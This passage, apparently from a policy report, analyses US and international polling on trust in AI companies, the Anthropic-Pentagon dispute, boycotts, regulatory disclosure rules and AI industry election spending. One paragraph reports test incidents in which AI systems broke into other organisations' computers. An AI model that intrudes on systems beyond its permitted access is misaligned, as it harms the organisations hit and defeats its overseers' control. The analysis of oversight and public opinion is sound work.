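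That agreement disappeared once pollsters named the two sides. From 8 to 12 March, Change Research asked 1,541 registered voters whether they sided with Anthropic or Hegseth.

| Group | Anthropic | Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 47% | 31% |
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

The parties differ by 8 points on the principle and 64 points on the dispute. Some of the difference may come from wording, since Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) described Anthropic's rules as meant to prevent misuse and Hegseth's position as a duty to support national defence without conditions. Party loyalty must also have shaped many answers, but it can't fully explain the support for Anthropic, because independents favoured the company by more than three to one. The small partisan gap in Anthropic's Axios Harris rating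 doesn't contradict this, because most of those interviews took place before the contract ended.

Publicity probably also explains much of the increased interest in Claude. Between the first and second quarters of 2026, the share of Gen Z adults who would consider Claude rose from 14.2% to 28.1%, but the share who would consider OpenAI also rose, from 10.1% to 22.1%, according to YouGov data reported by Search Engine Journal (2026). OpenAI's rise would be unlikely if young people were punishing it for its deal. Among recent AI users surveyed by YouGov, the share who preferred Claude rose only 0.8 points between February and July, far less than the share who preferred Gemini, whose maker had no part in the dispute.

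Online posts suggest that anger at OpenAI was stronger than admiration for Anthropic. Pulsar, a firm that analyses online conversation, scored how positively people talked about each company. Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 after the deal, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. Public trust moved far less than the app charts did, and each company's net trust changed only slightly over the year to April. The few hundred thousand people who can push an app to the top of a chart are too few to change a national poll.

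App data don't include users' politics, so nobody can tell how many of Claude's new users were Democrats. A tracking firm could find out by surveying its own panel. If Republicans who dislike surveillance also moved to Claude, that would be good evidence that some people chose it because of the limits on its use rather than because of who opposed it.

### The QuitGPT campaign

The boycott of ChatGPT started before the Pentagon deal. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* traces it to the news that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a political group supporting President Trump. Others joined because US immigration authorities used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. Neither complaint is about whether OpenAI's models are safe.

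Organisers counted about 17,000 pledges to cancel at that stage. After the Pentagon deal they claimed more than 2.5 million supporters, but according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*, this total combines people who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott on social media. Even if all of them had left, ChatGPT would have lost about 0.3% of its 900 million weekly users. The share of revenue lost could have been larger, because the campaign targeted paying subscribers.

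QuitGPT's advice on alternatives to ChatGPT only loosely matched the companies' safety grades. It recommended Claude, Gemini and several services that it considered more private, and strongly advised against Grok. Users who switched from ChatGPT to Gemini moved from OpenAI to Google, which has a slightly lower safety grade.

### Grok's users during the scandal

Blacker (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Market Share Falls to 45% While Google Gemini Climbs to 25%* that Grok's share of daily chatbot users in the United States rose from 12% in December to a record 15.2% in January, when its sexualised images were in the news. It stayed above 15% in February. If users leave when a company behaves badly, Grok's share should have fallen. The coverage may have attracted curious people, and some may have come to make such images themselves.

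xAI lost trust over the same winter, but the people who stopped trusting it and the people who used Grok were probably not the same. Most Americans have never used Grok, so they had no account to close. A company can lose the public's trust without losing a single customer.

Grok's US daily users did fall later, by 28.2% between April and June, mostly because casual users left. By then the scandal was months old, and more of Grok's users had begun using Claude as well. In August, a new model raised Grok's downloads by 16.6% and brought the first monthly rise in daily users since February. This timing fits competition and product releases much better than it fits the scandal.

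Apptopia's monthly comparison leaves out Character.AI, and there doesn't seem to be comparable public data on whether the service lost users after the lawsuits over teenagers' deaths.

### What businesses buy

Businesses have more reason than consumers to look into a supplier's safety record, and some employ people to do it. Anthropic has gained business customers. Data from Ramp, which processes companies' spending, show that 56% of organisations that pay for generative AI were buying from Anthropic in March 2026, up from 29% a year earlier. The figure for OpenAI was 84%, slightly lower than in 2025.

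Most of this growth must have come before Anthropic refused the Pentagon, though Digiday presents it as one of the rewards for refusing. The figures cover a whole year, and the refusal came at the very end of it. The two shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of these organisations were buying from both companies. The figures by company size don't suggest that buyers were checking safety records either. Large enterprises are the most likely to have specialists who could do so, yet Anthropic's share was between 54% and 57% at businesses of every size, while OpenAI did best among the largest, at 91%. No published purchasing data seem to record why a business chose one AI supplier over another.

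The Pentagon is a very large customer whose reasons for switching are public. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't remove its limits on Claude's use, and Anthropic sued. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the Pentagon stopped using Claude only in October, about eight months after the dispute began. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was running inside several of its systems. In the meantime it expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and xAI, all of which have lower safety grades than Anthropic.

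## What the gap means for democratic oversight

Customers put little pressure on AI companies, because they rarely leave and mostly can't see how the companies handle safety. Voters can also have the government set rules and check the companies for them. Polls suggest that large majorities want this, although many of the same people doubt that the government would do it well.

### Rules in place of trust

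In June 2026, Verasight asked 1,690 US adults about three possible rules for the most powerful AI systems. Requiring companies to publish their safety test results and requiring an independent review before release each had 89% support, while letting the federal government block a risky system had 81%. The published results include no "don't know" answers, so people who had never thought about these rules seem to have had to pick a side, which probably raised the totals.

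Support stays high when a pollster mentions a drawback. In a September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% of respondents said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 9% said they should not. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping work on powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

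Public opinion looks less settled when surveys also let people say they worry about too much regulation. In a 2025 survey reported by Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans thought federal AI rules would not go far enough, 27% thought they would go too far, and about a third weren't sure. The 89% in Verasight's poll therefore probably includes many people who would accept a rule but wouldn't ask for one.

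After the summer's incidents, in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers during tests, YouGov asked Britons who was most responsible. 56% named the company that built and deployed the system, 14% individual researchers and engineers, and 8% government. To prevent such incidents, 61% supported stricter government rules for testing, 42% supported independent audits before deployment, and 24% supported self-regulation. Britons may still be almost as keen on audits as Americans are. YouGov seems to have let people choose from a list of measures, whereas Verasight asked about each one separately, and people usually pick fewer items from a list than they would approve one by one.

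People also seem to want regulation to protect them more than to protect businesses that AI might disrupt. Stanford HAI cites an Ipsos survey with Google, itself an AI developer, in which 58% of people worldwide cared more about advancing science and medicine through AI than about using regulation to protect industries. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, where the choice was between innovation and people's safety, participants favored safety.

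### Distrust of companies and of government

Many Americans who want AI rules have little confidence in the government that would enforce them. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that in February, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in US companies to develop and use it responsibly. These figures add up to 126%, so at least 26% of adults had little or no confidence in both. The survey covered 5,119 people, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*.

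| Little or no confidence in | Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government to regulate AI | All adults | 62% | 67% |
| | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |
| Companies to act responsibly | All adults | 59% | 59% |
| | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |

The parties swapped places after Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president. Some of this could be a response to policy, because the Trump administration has favoured lighter regulation, which gives people who want strict rules a reason to lose confidence. But Republicans also became more confident in the companies, and Democrats less, so party loyalty probably affected both answers. The two shifts in confidence in companies cancelled each other out, so the overall figure stayed at 59%.

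Changing the party in power wouldn't reassure everyone either. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which 23% trusted Democrats to do a better job on AI, 21% trusted Republicans, and 39% trusted neither. Eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, an average of 54% of people trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore, at 81%, and lowest in the United States. The table shows some of these figures alongside Laughlin's scores for ChatGPT.

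| Country | Trust their government to regulate AI | ChatGPT net trust |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 76% | +54.8 |
| Thailand | 70% | +45.7 |
| Mexico | 67% | +47.8 |
| India | 65% | +72.5 |
| Spain | 55% | +35.8 |
| Germany | 49% | +21.8 |
| South Korea | 46% | +47.1 |
| France | 42% | +19.9 |
| Canada | 40% | +3.0 |
| United Kingdom | 39% | +11.2 |
| Japan | 32% | +21.0 |
| United States | 31% | +18.0 |

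The two measures correlate at about .66 across 18 countries in both surveys, but at only about .3 among the 12 richest. As with trust in institutions generally, most of the correlation comes from the divide between rich and emerging economies. Some of it may also reflect unrepresentative online samples in emerging economies. If the pattern is real, people who rely heavily on AI companies also tend to rely heavily on the officials who are supposed to oversee those companies.

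The American figure depends on the question asked. In a Pew survey from the same spring, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% didn't. Americans trusted the European Union about as much, at 43%. Across 25 countries in that survey, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

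An American intervention in June 2026 shows how little the public may learn about a regulator's decision. On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it would need a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign employees, access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The law firm Mayer Brown called this use of export controls unprecedented in its briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026), probably because it had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

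The ban lasted 18 days. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement in a post on X. In the post, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited the department's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach the wrong people. Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

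In a Verasight poll taken a week into the ban, more than half of Americans didn't know enough about the case to say whom they trusted more to judge the model. Among the rest, 68% favoured the government over Anthropic. More people had a view on who should have the final say in such disputes generally, with 49% choosing the government, 15% choosing AI companies, and 35% unsure. The government's share among people with a view was higher on this question, at 77%.

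This can be compatible with Pew's finding that more Americans lack confidence in the government than in the companies, because Pew asked whether the government could regulate effectively, while Verasight asked who should decide. Someone may think that officials don't understand AI and still prefer them to a company that profits from the release. In Mayer and colleagues' model, people may doubt the government's ability and the companies' benevolence. If so, a regulator could gain trust by hiring more technical staff, in a way that a company can't.

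Even people who followed the case closely had little evidence to judge it by. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* points out that the government had not published its order, so the public couldn't check why it considered the models too dangerous for foreigners on 12 June, or what had changed by the end of the month. People also had conflicting evidence about Anthropic, which had the best safety grade but which the government had just stopped from offering its best models. Both judgements could be right, because a very capable model may be more dangerous than a weaker one even if its maker is more careful.

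### Does distrust create demand for rules?

People might want regulation because they distrust AI companies. If so, greater trust in a company would weaken support for rules, and anyone who wants strict rules should hope for more distrust.

Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey contradicts this. On a seven-point scale of agreement that AI requires regulation, people with high trust in technology firms scored 0.13 points higher than people with low trust, a difference that could be due to chance. A second analysis, which looked only at whether people agreed, found a link in the same direction that is unlikely to be due to chance. Trust in government made no clear difference.

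Perceived risk and knowledge of AI were better predictors. People who saw AI as a high risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it as a low risk. People who correctly answered three factual questions about AI, one of which had "Anthropic" as its answer, scored 0.26 points higher than everyone else.

Other polls also suggest that people can support oversight without distrusting AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, but only 9% opposed independent safety standards. So even if every opponent trusted the leaders, most people who trusted them didn't oppose the standards. Gen Z trusts AI brands least of any generation, yet in Verasight's poll 16% of adults under 30 opposed independent review, compared with 6% of those over 65.

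Country averages don't fit the argument either. Support for regulation was highest in China, the UK and the US, and the Chinese rate AI companies far more favourably than the British or Americans do. Support was lowest, though still substantial, in India and South Africa, where trust in ChatGPT is high.

A sudden loss of trust could still increase support for rules. Lundgren and Tallberg interviewed each person only once, so they could not test for this. Trust may also matter more for drastic measures such as bans, as Bullock and colleagues' survey suggested. For ordinary regulation, however, the evidence suggests that a company can become more trusted without reducing public support for rules.

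### Less reward for careful companies

If the public distrusts every company equally, it gives none of them a reason to improve. This is the same problem as in Akerlof's model, but with low trust instead of low prices. There are signs of it in the United States, where Meta lost trust in the year that its safety grade rose. The main exception is xAI, which lost trust around the time of the Grok scandal.

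People are also suspicious of the rules that AI companies propose. In Verasight's poll, far more people thought these proposals mainly benefit the companies than thought they mainly protect the public. Adults under 30 were the most suspicious, with 53% saying the proposals mainly benefit the companies.

The suspicion that AI companies support regulation out of self-interest is reasonable up to a point. A rule that requires expensive tests may be easy for OpenAI to afford but ruinous for a small rival. But supporting some proposals is better evidence of good intentions than supporting others. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework, so it would lose little by supporting a law that makes every company publish one. It would risk much more by supporting a law that lets outside reviewers block a release. If people dismiss support for either law as self-serving, a company earns no extra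 trust by backing the more demanding one.

Distrust does less damage where the law requires care, because a company that must pass an outside review before release has a reason to be careful whether or not anyone gives it credit. Blanket distrust does the most harm where safety is voluntary, as much of it still is in the United States.

### People with no vote over the companies

Most people who use ChatGPT live outside the United States and can't vote for the politicians who regulate OpenAI. Foreigners had no say, for example, in the June order about their access to two models.

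High trust abroad could make the problem worse. If people in India and Nigeria are content with American AI companies, their governments have less reason to demand local safety tests or protections. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment offers some support for this. It found a clear preference for government rules over self-regulation by technology firms only in China, Germany, the UK and the US.

Low trust in the state is another possible reason, especially in Brazil, where people slightly preferred self-regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg cite research showing that people prefer alternatives to the state when it is poorly equipped to govern a complicated technology. In the Ipsos survey, 48% of Brazilians trusted their government to regulate AI, compared with 65% of people in India. Brazilians' preference for self-regulation may reflect their view of the government more than their view of AI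 companies such as OpenAI.

People outside the US and China seem to want a say in AI through international rules. In the same experiment, respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK preferred international regulation to national regulation. The two publics with the most influence over frontier companies were the least interested in sharing that influence. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

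Countries without frontier companies still have some power, because they can set conditions for selling to their citizens. The EU does this for about 450 million people, and a company that improves its testing to satisfy the EU may use the same tests everywhere. Smaller or poorer countries have less to bargain with, since a company might leave rather than comply.

### Leaving the judgement to someone else

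Democracies regulate aircraft and medicines without voters having to inspect or test them. They could do the same with AI if a competent body judged the companies and had the power to act. It would then hardly matter that few Americans can tell Anthropic from xAI. This argument is strong, and it is consistent with Anthropic's survey, in which Americans trusted independent experts far more than the government or AI companies to make decisions about AI.

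The public would still have to judge the reviewing body. Suppose that half of all new models are safe enough to release. A good reviewer approves 90% of the safe models and 20% of the unsafe ones. A captured reviewer, who is too close to the companies, approves 95% of both. An approved model then has about an 82% chance of being safe if the reviewer is good, and a 50% chance if the reviewer is captured.

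| What the public knows about the reviewer | Chance that an approved model is safe |
|---|---|
| It is good | 82% |
| It is captured | 50% |
| It is equally likely to be good or captured | 62% |

A captured reviewer's approval is worthless because it leaves the chance that the model is safe at 50%, where it was before the review. If people can't tell whether a reviewer is captured, even a good reviewer's approval raises their confidence by only 12 percentage points instead of 32. Regulators and auditors therefore need to publish enough for others to check their work, which is also the condition under which trust and safety go together in Alalawi and colleagues' model.

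Judging one or two reviewers is much easier than judging ten companies. Journalists, academics and rival parties can examine a reviewer's record, and voters can replace the politicians who appoint a bad one. Making reviewers independent is harder. METR could review Anthropic only on terms the company accepted, but a law could give reviewers access without the company's permission.

Partisanship is another obstacle. If Democrats lose confidence in a regulator whenever a Republican is president, and Republicans lose confidence whenever a Democrat is, about half the public will doubt its approvals at any time. A regulator whose members serve long terms and come from both parties might reduce this problem, but Pew's evidence is about the government in general and doesn't show whether people would view such a regulator differently.

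### What the rules let people see

Several governments now require frontier companies to disclose how they handle safety, but much of the information goes only to officials.

| Rules | What companies publish | What goes only to officials | Independent review before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety frameworks and model reports where these help to assess or reduce risk | Full frameworks and model reports, serious incidents | Required by the code, with exceptions |
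| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework, reasons for major changes to it, and a report on each new frontier model | Serious incidents, risks from models used inside the company | Not required, but companies must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | Not required |
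| US federal framework | Nothing | Early access to models, if companies agree | Voluntary government testing |

California's law deals most directly with broken promises. A large company can still weaken a pledge to pause, but when it makes a major change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It must not make false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for each violation. These disclosures help the public only if journalists or researchers compare the versions and people hear about the result.

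Europe's rules give officials more power and information. The European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Companies that follow the code of practice have to send the Commission detailed reports, but citizens see mostly summaries. Europeans can reasonably rely on this arrangement if they trust the Commission, but they will find it hard to check whether it is doing its job.

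There are good reasons for secrecy, since a full account of how a model could help make a weapon would be dangerous. But a regulator could publish its verdict without the details, for example by listing which models passed which tests and which companies reported an incident late. From 2027, Californian officials will publish anonymised summaries of incidents. These will show whether incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies the public should trust less.

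Federal oversight is the least visible. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), a Lawfare article, describes a June executive order that lets companies voluntarily give the government access to top models for up to 30 days before release. The article argues that this arrangement amounts to licensing in practice, given what happened to Anthropic. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

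The rules so far fall short of what Americans told Verasight they wanted. California's law partly provides for the publication of test results. No American law requires the independent review that 89% supported. The government has blocked models, which 81% supported in principle, but it used export controls to do so and didn't publish its reasons.

### How much voters care

Wide support for a rule gives politicians little reason to pass it if few people would base their vote on it. In an October survey of 1,119 adults, 35% said AI was among the most important issues to their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, which came first, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters chose the economy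 as the single most important issue facing the country, and three in ten chose the state of democracy.

Congressional staff expected even less interest from voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that only 6% of senior staffers put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. The staffers could choose only three, so this doesn't prove that they misjudged the public. But staff who think voters don't care about AI have little reason to spend time on it.

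A small group can outweigh a larger one if its members feel more strongly about an issue. For example, 86% support independent safety standards and 9% oppose them. If 2% of the supporters and 20% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a politician who backed the standards would gain 1.7 votes in every 100 and lose 1.8.

Public opinion has had a clear effect where people could vote on AI directly. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on 3 November. A data centre, with its address and electricity bill, is easier to picture than a requirement for outside testing. Voters also can't easily tell whether a candidate who promises "guardrails" would support such a requirement.

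### Money from the companies

AI companies and their leaders have paid for campaigns on both sides of AI regulation, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. One super PAC, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports that it has received $125 million from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, has received $40 million from Anthropic.

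The side closer to public opinion therefore depends heavily on one AI company, which is awkward when so many people suspect that companies propose rules to benefit themselves. Koltai notes that Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the network, doesn't have to disclose its donors, whereas Leading the Future does. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has barred a nonprofit linked to the network from spending the company's donations on elections.

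Koltai analysed more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future funded one ad praising a Democrat for fighting Trump's movement and another calling a Republican a "MAGA warrior". Public First's groups likewise supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience. Someone who saw these ads could vote for a candidate without learning that AI policy was the reason for them. This weakens the link between what people want from AI companies and whom they elect, whichever side pays.

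The results suggest that money couldn't easily decide the outcome either. Stan cites a count that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Most of the Republicans whom either side backed in the closest races lost. Sledge found that 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. Supporting a candidate who is almost certain to win does little to change who sits in Congress, though it may make the winner more willing to listen.

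The most expensive contest was the June primary for a safe Democratic congressional seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, a disclosure law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.
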